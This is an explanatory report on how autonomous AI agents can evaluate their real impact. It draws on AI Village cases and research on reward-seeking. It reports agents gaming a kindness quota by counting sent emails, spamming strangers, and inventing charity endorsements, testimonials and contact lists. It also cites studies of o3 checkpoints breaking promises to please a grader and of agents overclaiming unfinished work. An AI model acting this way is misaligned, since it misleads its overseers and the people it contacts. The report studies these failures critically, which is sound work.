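# How autonomous AI agents should evaluate the real impact of their own interventions

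## Activity, output, outcome and impact

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own, using tools such as email and a web browser. Some of the goals people now give agents are open-ended, such as "reduce global poverty as much as you can", which has no known correct answer and no clear end point. Impact evaluation is the branch of social science concerned with judging such efforts. Evaluators ask how much a result differs from what would have happened without the effort, rather than how much work was done or how good the result looks. They developed their methods for programs run by people, such as job training and cash transfers, and there appears to be no established procedure for AI agents. Much of the method still applies, because the effect of an action is calculated the same way whether a person or a machine took it.

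### The results chain

Evaluators often describe a project as a results chain. In the World Bank handbook *Impact evaluation in practice*, the chain runs from inputs (staff, budget) through activities and outputs to outcomes. An activity is what the actor does, and an output is what the activity directly produces. An outcome is a change in the people or things that the goal is about, whatever caused it.

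In practice, the most important distinction is between outputs and outcomes. A ministry that introduces a new mathematics curriculum can count the textbooks it has delivered, but it has little control over whether teachers use them and pupils learn more. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a standard vocabulary for aid agencies, makes the same distinction, describing outputs as "within the control of the implementing team and attributable to it".

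A group of AI agents got partway up this chain in October 2025. They belonged to the AI Village, a public project in which agents pursue open-ended goals, and the organizers had told them to reduce global poverty. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), they built a benefits screener, a web page that asks visitors about their circumstances and lists the welfare programs they may qualify for. Their activity included emails to more than 50 organizations. Their output was one working screener, which covered six countries and more than 15 programs. The outcome was nil, because nobody used it, and so was the impact. (An AI model wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies, so the exact counts deserve some caution.)

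When a tool has no users, its outcome and impact are both zero, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Suppose a second agent builds the same tool but happens to find users. It writes to 60 organizations, which is activity. The tool works and covers 15 programs, which is output. One food bank forwards the link to the 1,000 people on its mailing list, and 200 of them fill in the form. Three months later, 120 of those 200 are receiving a benefit they did not have before, which is an outcome. The agent could truthfully report that "120 of our users gained a benefit."

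But some of the 120 would have applied anyway, for example because a caseworker would have mentioned the program or because they had already filled in half the form. If 80 of the 200 users would have gained a benefit without the tool, the impact is 120 − 80 = 40 people. The agent in this example could truthfully report 60, 15, 120 or 40, but only the 40 measures what it changed.

"Impact" also has another meaning, which causes a good deal of confusion. The OECD uses it for the higher-level or longer-term effects that follow from outcomes, so a screener's impact might be lower child poverty in a region ten years later. In that sense, impact comes only at the end of the chain, whereas the counterfactual sense applies anywhere along it. One can ask how many of next week's benefit claims would have occurred anyway, and ask the same about a fall in poverty over ten years. World Bank evaluators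 have recorded four definitions of "impact evaluation", only one of which centers on the difference that a project made. An agent deciding what to do next needs that definition, and this report uses "impact" in that sense from here on.

### Two outcomes for one person

The definition becomes exact with a little notation. Take one person and one outcome, Y, which equals 1 if the person gains a benefit within three months and 0 if not. Write Y(1) for the person's outcome if they use the screener, and Y(0) for the same person's outcome over the same three months if they do not. The impact of the screener on that person is

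Y(1) − Y(0).

The World Bank handbook gives the same formula as α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0), where P is the program, and applies it to any unit a program might affect, such as a household, school or business. The outcome Y can be a quantity as well as a yes or no. For a fundraising agent, it could be the dollars a charity receives in a year.

For someone who used the screener, Y(0) is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it because that quarter can't be rerun without the tool. The handbook's example is a "Mr. Unfortunate", who takes a red pill and dies five days later. The pill may have killed him, or he may have taken it because he was already very ill. An investigator can't tell which, because nobody can observe how he would have fared without the pill.

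Better record-keeping does not solve this. An agent can log every click, message and visitor, and its logs will still hold only one of the two terms for each person. The invented case makes the gap concrete. Suppose an all-knowing observer could sort the 200 users by both of their outcomes:

| Users | Y(1), with the tool | Y(0), without it | Impact on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 who would gain a benefit either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
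| 50 who gain one only with the tool | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 who would gain one only without the tool | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 70 who would gain none either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's records contain 120 people with a new benefit and 80 without. The agent cannot use them to distinguish the 70 people who would have received the benefit anyway from the 50 who received it because of the tool. It also cannot distinguish the 10 people whom the screener harmed from the 70 in the last row, whom no tool could have helped. The screener wrongly told those 10 that they did not qualify, and they gave up.

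What evaluators can recover is an average. For a group of N people, the average effect is the sum of the individual impacts divided by N:

average effect = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)].

Because the average of a set of differences equals the difference of the averages, this is also the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). In the example that is 120/200 − 80/200 = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or 20 extra claimants for every hundred users. Most of impact evaluation depends on this rearrangement, because it allows the second average to come from different people. If another group resembles the users closely enough, its outcomes without the tool can stand in for the users' own outcomes without it, which nobody can observe. In the World Bank handbook's illustration, children who receive extra pocket money eat six candies each on average and similar children who do not receive it eat four, so the average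 effect of the money is two candies.

The handbook sets three conditions for the stand-in group, which evaluators call a comparison group. The two groups must be alike on average in the absence of the program, they must be likely to respond to it in the same way, and neither may have more exposure than the other to another intervention during the study, such as extra trips to the candy store. Because this method works with averages, the 50 people whom the screener helped and the 10 whom it harmed appear only as a net figure of 40.

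An agent that reports an average effect should also state which group it covers. If the forwarded link made no difference to the 800 people who ignored it, the same 40 extra claimants are an effect of 0.20 per user but only 0.04 per person on the mailing list. Evaluators call the average for everyone offered a program the "intention-to-treat" estimate, and the average for those who took it up "treatment-on-the-treated". Both are correct, but an agent deciding whether to email another thousand people should use the first, because the second would overestimate the gain fivefold.

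### Where the methods come from

These ideas developed in the evaluation of social programs. The World Bank's evaluation department has carried out impact evaluations since 1979, but when it reviewed 78 of its studies, it counted only 21 impact evaluation reports that were based on a counterfactual. The OECD committee that coordinates foreign aid set out common evaluation criteria in 1991 (OECD, *Evaluation Criteria*, 2019) and published its first glossary of terms in 2002. Development economists adopted the randomized trial from medicine. They chose at random which villages or schools would receive a program, so that the others formed a fair comparison group. The best-known network of these researchers, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), now also funds evaluations of AI in social programs.

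GiveWell, an American nonprofit, recommends charities to donors based on how much good an extra dollar is likely to do. It draws on those trials, but it also asks whether someone else would have paid for the work anyway, which a trial seldom shows.

Asking what would have happened anyway can reverse the ranking of two results. *The Case for Counterfactual Thinking in Nonprofit Fundraising* (Center for Global Development, 2025), by the economist Seema Jayachandran, compares a nonprofit that wins a $2 million government contract against three qualified rivals with one that persuades a rich donor to give $1 million instead of buying a bigger yacht. If a rival would have done equally good work with the contract, beneficiaries gain almost nothing from the nonprofit's win, whereas the donation brings $1 million of new money to the cause. Jayachandran adds that the contract does more good only if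 the nonprofit is at least twice as effective as its next-best peer. If the nonprofit does e units of good per million dollars and its rival does r, winning the contract adds 2e − 2r and the donation adds e, so the contract adds more only when e is greater than 2r.

Few nonprofits reason like this, Jayachandran explains, because the counterfactual is abstract, it is disheartening to think that others would have managed without you, and the estimate is hard to make and easy to manipulate. Jayachandran therefore advises keeping total revenue as a measure and reporting a rough estimate of net impact beside it. An AI agent presumably has no pride in winning a grant to overcome, but net impact is just as hard for it to measure, and the estimate is just as easy to manipulate when the agent makes it itself.

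### The AI Village

Few public records show agents working on goals like these. One of the longest comes from the AI Village, which has run every weekday since April 2025. Its operator, AI Digest, publishes explainers about AI and belongs to Sage, an American charity.

Each agent in the Village is a commercial or open-source language model with its own computer, full internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a group chat shared with the other agents. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a loop. The model receives a prompt with its situation, its memory and recent events, then chooses one action, such as a click or a message. A server carries out the action, and the model receives a new prompt with a fresh screenshot. About every 40 actions, the agent writes down what to remember and starts a new session from those notes. It can query the Village's history,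 but by default its knowledge of its past achievements comes from its own summaries.

Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the organizers set 16 goals for 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek between April and December 2025. Each goal lasted between 20 and 80 hours. The goals listed on AI Digest's timeline include raising money for charity, staging a live event, running competing merchandise stores, conducting an experiment on human subjects and making a popular daily puzzle. In the early months, human viewers could join the chat, and they often got the agents unstuck or led them astray. The organizers then closed the chat to everyone but the agents, and now step in only a few times a week. They also require agents to ask for approval before contacting anyone new because, Binksmith writes, agents often overestimated the value of their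 outreach to the recipient or didn't consider it at all. Kozobarich, an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the project has grown from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight.

Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs of agent behavior, not controlled measurements". They show that a behavior can happen, but not how often it happens or what causes it. The Village runs only one copy of most models, each with its own accumulated memory, so an odd habit may come from the model or from something that happened to that copy. Agents also interfere with one another, and a strong agent may do worse in a group than it would alone. Most of the agents use a computer through its mouse and screen, which was a particular weakness of the early 2025 models. Those models are also well behind current ones, and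 Tekofsky found the agents of late 2025 far more truthful and persistent than those of spring 2025.

The agents' impact is also hard to measure because there is no second Village in which they stayed idle. Even the outcomes are poor guides to the agents' ability. The 2025 fundraiser brought in about $2,000, while much more capable agents raised only $510 when they repeated it in 2026. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human following. The Village's great strength is its documentation. The organizers have released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who can compare what an agent reported with what it did.

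### The order of the task

To evaluate an agent's work on a goal of this kind, an evaluator should first choose the outcome before the agent acts, since anyone who chooses afterwards can pick whichever number happened to rise. The next step is to estimate the counterfactual, even if the first attempt is only a guess at how many of the screener's users would have claimed anyway. A comparison provides evidence for that estimate, and it is easiest to arrange before the emails are sent, when the agent can still hold some of them back. The evaluator should then check the figures against records that the agent did not write, such as server logs and bank statements, because a comparison cannot correct a count of users who never existed. If several agents or people contributed to the result, the credit should be divided so that the shares do not add up to more than the whole. The last step is to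 decide whether to carry on, change the plan or stop.

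## Why agents come to count praise and activity

An agent checking its own progress has plenty of evidence about its activity and almost none about its impact. Sent emails and thank-you notes accumulate as a by-product of its work, but there is no similar record of what would have happened without it. A charity's accounts, for example, don't distinguish a donor who would have given anyway from one who would not have. The agent has to make a separate effort to estimate that difference.

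Agents can also count activity sooner than impact. In the invented screener example, the agent could count its emails the same day and its visitors within about a week, but the new benefits took three months to appear. Tekofsky reports that the organizers of the AI Village set a new goal every one to four weeks. An agent there is therefore usually working on another goal before any such outcome exists.

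A vanity metric is a number that makes the actor look successful but is a poor measure of impact. The entrepreneur Eric Ries popularized the term around 2010 in writing about start-ups, whose founders liked to show investors the total number of people who had ever signed up. That total can't fall, even if the product is losing all its users. Counts of emails sent and organizations contacted have the same defect. Such counts can be accurate, but checking them more carefully doesn't make them better measures of impact.

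### The kindness week

On December 22, 2025, the Village's organizers asked ten agents to do random acts of kindness. Their kickoff message, which appears in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), called for as many acts as possible by the end of the week, for a variety of people. It also set a condition: an act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. (An AI model wrote the account of events that follows the message, so its counts are approximate.)

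The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to software developers, teachers and craft bloggers. On the first day Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24, and the agents built spreadsheets to track them. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), uses the project's public logs to reconstruct how Opus sent one of these emails. On Christmas Day, Opus chose to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. It found an email address for him by adding ".patch" to the URL of a change to Go's code on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote six paragraphs about his career and worked through a checklist that the agents called "Law M". It confirmed that it had clicked Send, that the "Message sent" notice had appeared, that the Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, and that the new email was at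 the top with the right time. After these four checks, it logged the act as complete.

All four checks were about sending, so they did not test the organizers' condition, which was about the recipient. At least one email even discouraged the confirmation the agents needed. GPT-5.2 thanked the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, under a subject line that included "no reply needed". That was considerate toward busy strangers, but a recipient who followed it would not write back to confirm that the act was welcome.

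By the end of Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts. They had one confirmed warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business, so their score under the organizers' rule was about 1.

Then the complaints came in. The developer Dan Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the subject. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop." Pike posted a furious, obscene message on the social network Bluesky. The next day the organizers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and they complied at once. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, publicly told Willison that the team should probably have made the change earlier, during the poverty goal. He added that people had reacted more negatively than the team had predicted, which means the team had also misjudged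 the recipients, though by less than the agents had.

Even if the agents had followed the organizers' rule, they could always have raised their scores by writing to more strangers, because the rule gave a point for every pleased recipient and took none away for an annoyed one. This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People now usually use the law more broadly to mean that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Thanks are ordinarily a fair sign of help, because people mostly thank those who have helped them. But an agent with a quota of thanks can also get them by asking for them, by flattering people, or by contacting so many that a few are bound to be polite. The more it relies on those methods, the less accurately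 its total measures how much it has helped.

The kindness agents replaced the official measure with an easier one rather than gaming it. They counted the messages they could verify they had sent, a number they could raise without anyone's cooperation.

### Who writes back

An agent that does count replies has a different problem, because the people who reply are not typical of the people it contacted. Suppose an agent emails 200 strangers. Ten are pleased, 60 are annoyed and the other 130 don't care. Of the pleased people, 20% write back, but only 2% of the annoyed people do, since most of them delete the message. The agent receives 10 × 0.20 = 2 thanks and 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 complaints, or about one. Judging by its inbox, the agent would think the project pleases more people than it annoys, even though it annoys six people for every one it pleases.

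The error follows a simple rule:

thanks ÷ complaints = (pleased ÷ annoyed) × (reply rate of the pleased ÷ reply rate of the annoyed).

Here the expected ratio of thanks to complaints is (10 ÷ 60) × (0.20 ÷ 0.02), or about 1.7. The agent sees this ratio but needs 10 ÷ 60, which it can't work out without knowing the two reply rates. Sending more email does not help. With 2,000 strangers, it would expect 20 thanks and 12 complaints, the same misleading ratio with more apparent support. In a small batch, there may also be no complaints at all by chance. If each of the 60 annoyed people has an independent 2% chance of writing, there is about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) that none of them does.

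The bias can also run the other way, because angry customers sometimes write more readily than contented ones. If the two reply rates in the example were reversed, the agent would expect 60 complaints for every thank-you, which would overstate the ratio of unhappy to contented customers tenfold. An agent should therefore treat its inbox as a poor sample, without assuming that the bias is in its favor.

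Most recipients say nothing, and their silence is easy to misread. According to AI Digest, the kindness agents interpreted it optimistically. In the invented case, about 197 people stay silent, of whom roughly 59 are annoyed and 8 are pleased, so silence is a worse sign than the replies. Complaints can also appear where the agent isn't looking, as when Pike complained on Bluesky, where an agent watching only its inbox would not have seen it.

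### Training on approval

Anyone who receives feedback could make these errors, but the way developers train AI models may make them more likely. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. For many tasks, the grader sees what the model delivered but not what it changed in the world. Suppose two agents finish the same outreach project. One reports "200 emails, two thanks, one complaint, effect unknown", and the other reports "200 verified acts of kindness and enthusiastic feedback". A grader who can't reach the recipients may well prefer the second report, and training would then strengthen whatever habits produced it.

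A model that has learned to pursue the grader's approval is hard to identify, because when the grader rewards the right thing, it behaves just like a model that pursues the real objective. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behavior changed accordingly. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training, from a run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

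The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on a large set of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these were reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, not how AI models behave, so that the copies would have no behavior to imitate. Each copy then attempted a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could not complete the task without breaking the promise. The researchers ran each copy about 300 times.

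| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The design gives the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in preliminary experiments, models told only one party's preference tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please its users. Stating that the leadership wants the opposite rules out that explanation.

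The team had first applied the same procedure to trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and the results count against another possible explanation, that the late checkpoint was simply more suggestible than the early one. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided increasingly with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Their behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader. On a second honesty test, about falsifying reports, the late checkpoint again responded much more strongly than the early one to what it believed about the grader.

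These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to put its grader's apparent wishes above its developers', but they don't show that this happened to the agents that wrote the thank-you emails. The Village used o3 for months, but it used the released model. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, most of which involved writing code.

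Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes a problem closer to the Village's, though on weaker evidence. Its author calls the behavior "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. On large tasks that were hard to check, models often skipped the difficult parts, then delivered long lists of what they had done, sometimes with checkmarks, which implied that the work was complete. When asked directly whether it had completed all its instructions, a model would typically admit at once that it had not. The author blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, and suspects a mix of learned habits more than any deliberate plan.

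The essay rests mostly on one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the author grants that this use was unusually demanding. But Opus 4.5 is the model that wrote to Pike and ticked four boxes afterwards. The author gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer. Estimating what an agent changed in the world is usually such a task. Newer models still have the problem, even on simpler work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that when coding agents left a file review incomplete, their final response misled the reader about it 80% of the time.

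Still, training may not be needed to explain what the agents did during the kindness week. They were told to do as many acts as they could, and they could count the emails in a Sent folder. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the same open-ended goal to models that differ only in how their developers graded them during training.

### The Heifer International case

False claims of success can also grow after the work is over, as an agent summarizes its own past and reads other agents' summaries. The clearest example comes from AI Village's poverty goal, which the organizers describe in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* after reading the agents' emails and memories.

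Claude Opus 4.1 built the benefits screener, and all the Claude agents then promoted it to charities by email. Only one charity answered, the antipoverty group Heifer International. One of its representatives wrote to Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both explicitly turned the agents down. Opus understood the reply it received, but Sonnet reasoned that because Heifer had "engaged with our outreach", its staff must have read and reviewed the tool. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this amounted to "social proof", a marketing term for the reassurance people take from seeing others approve of something.

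Over the next few dozen emails, the agents kept adding to the claim. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that a senior director had tested it. It told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had measured the tool's loading speed, when another agent, o3, had measured it. Haiku 4.5 announced that Heifer had fully adopted the screener and that one or two more charities were joining, which it had made up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until then perhaps the most truthful agent in the Village, added that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programs. Even Opus 4.1, which had read its own rejection correctly, eventually described the screener as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

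The organizers searched the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes before it acts, for a plan to deceive and found none. Opus's memory, which was included in every prompt it received, contained both its own record of the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof. The organizers' best guess was "doublethink", meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. According to Tekofsky, the Village's organizers later reviewed 109,000 summaries of such reasoning from many more goals and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did it. Agents do sometimes fabricate deliberately, but only about 0.06% of the summaries showed it.

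Repetition alone can cause much of this damage. Whenever an agent in the Village rewrites its notes, it may keep a claim and drop the qualification. If a qualifier such as "but they declined" had a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Invented details can similarly turn into accepted facts. When the agent o3 lacked information, it wrote in a plausible placeholder and later treated the placeholder as real. It once invented a contact list of 93 people for an event. The other agents believed it, and together they wasted more than eight hours.

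The process can start without another agent's mistake. When the agents promoted a daily puzzle game to journalists, nobody had passed them a false endorsement, yet most of the Claude agents drifted from the facts after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were using the puzzle in class. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials and engagement figures, and its recorded reasoning was only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Start-up pitches usually include such numbers, and the model supplied them because the pitch seemed to need them.

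Not every agent did this. All seven of the emails Gemini 2.5 Pro sent were truthful, while GPT-5 made up endorsements in some of its seven. Those numbers are too small to rank the models. But telling an agent to be honest in its final report is not enough, because by then the agent may have recorded in its memory, in good faith, a success that never happened.

### The same incentive in human organizations

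People who run social programs have often preferred not to find out what their programs achieved. *It pays to be ignorant* (Pritchett, 2002) tries to explain why governments so rarely evaluate their policies rigorously. In its model, a program's advocates need political support for its budget. A credible estimate of the program's impact may undermine that support, so they invest too little in producing one.

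Suppose a charity's success stories have convinced its backers that its training course raises incomes by 20%. They would stop funding it if they thought the figure was below 10%, and the staff privately expect a trial to find 5%. A 5% gain might well be worth the money, but publishing that result would end the course. If nobody runs the trial, the staff can keep reporting graduates and grateful letters without having to lie or stop caring about the trainees.

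Large agencies reward activity more directly. According to an article in Boston Review, the World Bank, the American aid agency USAID and education ministries reward staff for getting programs running rather than for learning whether they work. For a long time, these agencies measured performance mainly by the number of projects launched and the amount of money spent.

An AI agent has no career to protect, and it is unclear whether it has anything like a stake in its own success, but its operator may have such a stake. A company that sells fundraising agents benefits from a dashboard that shows how many donors were contacted, and loses from a trial that finds most of them would have given anyway. Pritchett's argument applies unchanged to that company, which also chooses the numbers the agent sees.

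### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The praise in the examples so far was scarce, misread or made up, but recipients can also be sincerely and widely grateful for a program that did them no good. The classic evidence comes from a study that Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, designed in the 1930s to test whether adult friendship and guidance would keep boys out of crime.

According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police in two Massachusetts cities recommended boys aged 5 to 13, both "difficult" and "average". Researchers matched the boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counselor. They began with 650 boys and kept 506, or 253 pairs, after wartime shortages forced cuts. The counselors visited about twice a month for five and a half years. McCord (1981), in *Consideration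 of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, adds that more than half of the treated boys received tutoring, almost half went to summer camp and over 100 received medical or psychiatric attention. The boys without counselors received no organized help.

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. The criminologist Joan McCord then traced the men in middle age, about 30 years after the program ended, and published the first results in 1978. McCord (1990), in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*, reports that two-thirds of those who answered her questions about the program said it had helped them. Her assistant recalls in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that some men said, unprompted, they would have gone to prison without their counselors.

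The treated men did worse than the control group. McCord counted an outcome as undesirable if a man had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Of the treated men, 42% had such an outcome, compared with 32% of the control group, a difference of about 25 men in groups of 253. The result surprised McCord so much that she redid the analysis from scratch. She concluded that neither the counselors nor the men they had counseled were good judges of the program's effects.

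The two outcomes from the first section help explain the men's mistake. A man who had stayed out of prison knew his own Y(1), his life with a counselor. When he said he would otherwise have gone to prison, he was making a claim about Y(0), his life without a counselor, which he had never lived. His matched partner gave better evidence about Y(0), because he came from a similar background and had no counselor. On average, the partners did no worse than the men who had counselors.

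The evidence that the program did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, traced the participants again 72 years after the intervention and no longer found a significant difference in early deaths. Eighteen treated men and 14 control men had died before age 40, a gap that chance could easily produce. The study covered only deaths, so it does not test McCord's findings on crime and alcoholism. The lesson about praise does not depend on harm, because if the program had no effect, the two-thirds of respondents who thought it had helped them were wrong.

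### When praise is good evidence

For some goals, appreciation is the outcome. An act of kindness that nobody welcomes has failed, and so has a comedy show that nobody enjoys. The Village's organizers were right to make the kindness goal depend on the recipients' reactions, because no log could show whether an act was welcome. Evaluating such a goal properly starts with asking people how they feel, but it also requires considering how they would have felt without the agent's intervention.

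Recipients of other kinds of help also know things that the agent does not. During the kindness week, Binksmith replied to DeepSeek-V3.2, another of the agents, pointing out a "localhost" limitation. A localhost address works only on the computer that uses it, so a link to it is useless to anyone else. Such a reply is more useful than a page of thanks because it identifies a fault that the agent can fix. Abramov's and van Rossum's complaints were similarly useful, and the agents could learn more about the project from them than from the 157 acts they had counted.

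People's actions can be stronger evidence than their words. Greg Boyle, a priest who runs a large program for former gang members in Los Angeles, argued on Freakonomics Radio that no gang member would walk through the door if the place did not help. Coming back week after week takes more effort than giving a polite reply, so it does show that people get something they value, though not necessarily what the program promises. The boys in Cambridge and Somerville may have loved summer camp, but it did not keep them out of court.

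Praise is most informative when everyone is asked, when somebody else does the asking, and when people can safely say no. Asking everyone, or a random sample, removes the bias in who writes back. If an independent surveyor chose 40 of the 200 strangers at random and all of them answered, the surveyor would expect about 2 to be pleased, 12 to be annoyed and 26 not to care, the same proportions as among all 200. Such a survey is itself an unsolicited email, so the agent would do better to try its message on a few willing people first. The surveyor should be separate because people are polite to someone who has just tried to help them, and because an agent can misread the answers, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it took a rejection as validation. A second agent that reads the first one's notes would not be separate enough. A family that depends on a charity for next month's food has good reason to praise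 this month's, unless its answers are anonymous and cannot affect what it receives.

McCord's survey came close to meeting these conditions. Researchers rather than counselors asked the questions, the program had been over for 30 years, and the men had nothing to lose by criticizing it. They were probably describing their feelings accurately, but they could not report the program's effect because they did not know how their lives would have gone without it. For the same reason, the screener's users can only guess at the answer to "Did we help you?" A survey should instead ask them about facts they know, such as whether they had already heard of the benefit and whether they had started an application before they found the tool.

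## Choosing the outcome before acting

An agent can't fail at "reduce global poverty as much as you can", because any result, including none, might be as much as it could do. For failure to be possible, someone has to write down before the work starts who should be better off, by what date, and what result would show that the plan had failed. Charities call the first part of this a "theory of change", and medical researchers call the rest "pre-registration". The AI Village's agents did neither when they took on global poverty in October 2025.

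### Two weeks on the poverty goal

According to AI Digest, o3 at first worked on a strategy paper while GPT-5 built a spreadsheet of welfare programs such as Brazil's Bolsa Família and SNAP, the American food benefit. The agents then turned the spreadsheet into eligibility rules that software could read, although the first version held only placeholder rows. They spent much of the first week trying to publish a website. One hosting company suspended their account, another put the site behind a password, and on the Friday they kept rechecking a page with a broken link to a Brazilian document.

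In the second week, Claude Opus 4.1 separately built the working benefits screener described in the first section. The agents prepared a launch on Reddit, with a message for each forum and links to track clicks, but Reddit blocked them. They sent their first emails to charities on October 28, eight days after the goal began, and reached more than 50 organizations. The next day they sent reminders with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines. A few automatic replies had promised an answer within five business days, but the goal would end before then.

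They spent the last day trying to add two spaces to a settings file that controlled how a site was published. The web editor did not save the change, and GitHub, the service that stored their code, rejected their logins. Seven attempts to upload the fix failed before the deadline. Nobody was using the site, so a successful upload would not have helped anyone.

### From the goal back to the first email

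"Global poverty" covers hundreds of millions of people, so the effect of a two-week project would not be visible in the total. An agent needs a group small enough for a change to be visible, such as adults in one American county who qualify for SNAP but don't receive it. Choosing a group also means choosing a country, which the agents avoided by covering six. An extra dollar usually matters more to a poor household in Nigeria than to one in the United States, so an agent that picks the American county should have a reason. One possible reason is the amount of aid that goes unclaimed. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Ramos, 2026) puts the federal benefits that eligible Americans fail to collect at more than $140 billion a year.

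A theory of change is a results chain that also states the assumption behind each link. A training guide by Ambitious Impact, an organization that helps start new charities, recommends working backward from the goal and stating a confidence level for each assumption. In one of its examples, a campaign to persuade parents of the value of vaccines will achieve nothing if the parents are already persuaded and the clinic is always closed.

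An agent that works backward from the outcome it wants considers early on how people will hear about a tool. For example, someone receives SNAP because they applied, they applied because they learned that they qualified, and they learned that from a screener sent by someone they trust. An agent that starts from what it can do, which is to build websites, asks who will send the link only after it has built the website.

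The table applies this to the screener. All the figures are invented, and each chance assumes that the links below it hold.

| Link, working back from the goal | Chance it holds | Cost of testing it (agent-hours) | Cost ÷ chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who learn they qualify apply and get SNAP | 40% | 10 | 17 |
| The screener's answers are right | 80% | 20, including building it | 100 |
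| People who receive the link finish the form | 50% | 4 | 8 |
| A local organization sends the link to its clients | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| People miss out because they don't know they qualify | 50% | 3 | 6 |

The chance that every link holds is the product of the five probabilities, or 0.8%. A chain is usually less likely to hold than it seems. Ambitious Impact uses "likely" to mean 55% to 80%, so a plan with five likely links has a 5% to 33% chance that all of them hold.

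The last column gives the order of testing. Suppose two links, A and B, cost c_A and c_B to test and hold with chances p_A and p_B, and the agent will abandon the plan as soon as one fails. Testing A first costs c_A + p_A × c_B on average, because the agent pays for the second test only if A holds. Testing B first costs c_B + p_B × c_A. The first total is smaller exactly when

c_A ÷ (1 − p_A) < c_B ÷ (1 − p_B).

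The agent should therefore start with the step that has the lowest number in the column, asking local organizations whether they would send the link. Asking before building takes 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 hours on average, while building before asking, as the agents did, takes 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6. Asking first would also have left enough time for a reply, since a charity that takes five business days to answer an email sent on October 20 replies on October 27, with most of a week left.

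There are two reasons to hesitate. An organization might turn down a description of a tool but accept the working tool, so a refusal before the tool is built is weaker evidence than a refusal afterward. Agents have also become much faster at writing software since 2025. With these figures, an agent should build the screener first if it can build it and check its answers in less than about 27 minutes. Current agents can produce a simple web form in that time, though checking its answers against the real SNAP rules may take longer.

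The bottom row also needs attention. Ramos attributes the unclaimed money partly to difficult paperwork, eligibility checks and renewals. A screener helps with the eligibility check, but someone who knows they qualify and gave up partway through the form needs a different tool.

### The four-level framework

The nearest thing to a standard theory of change for AI tools in the social sector comes from the Agency Fund, the Center for Global Development and the research group IDinsight. They published it about a year before Chia and Ravi's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* (2026) introduced a set of case studies. *About this playbook* sets out four levels, each with its own question:

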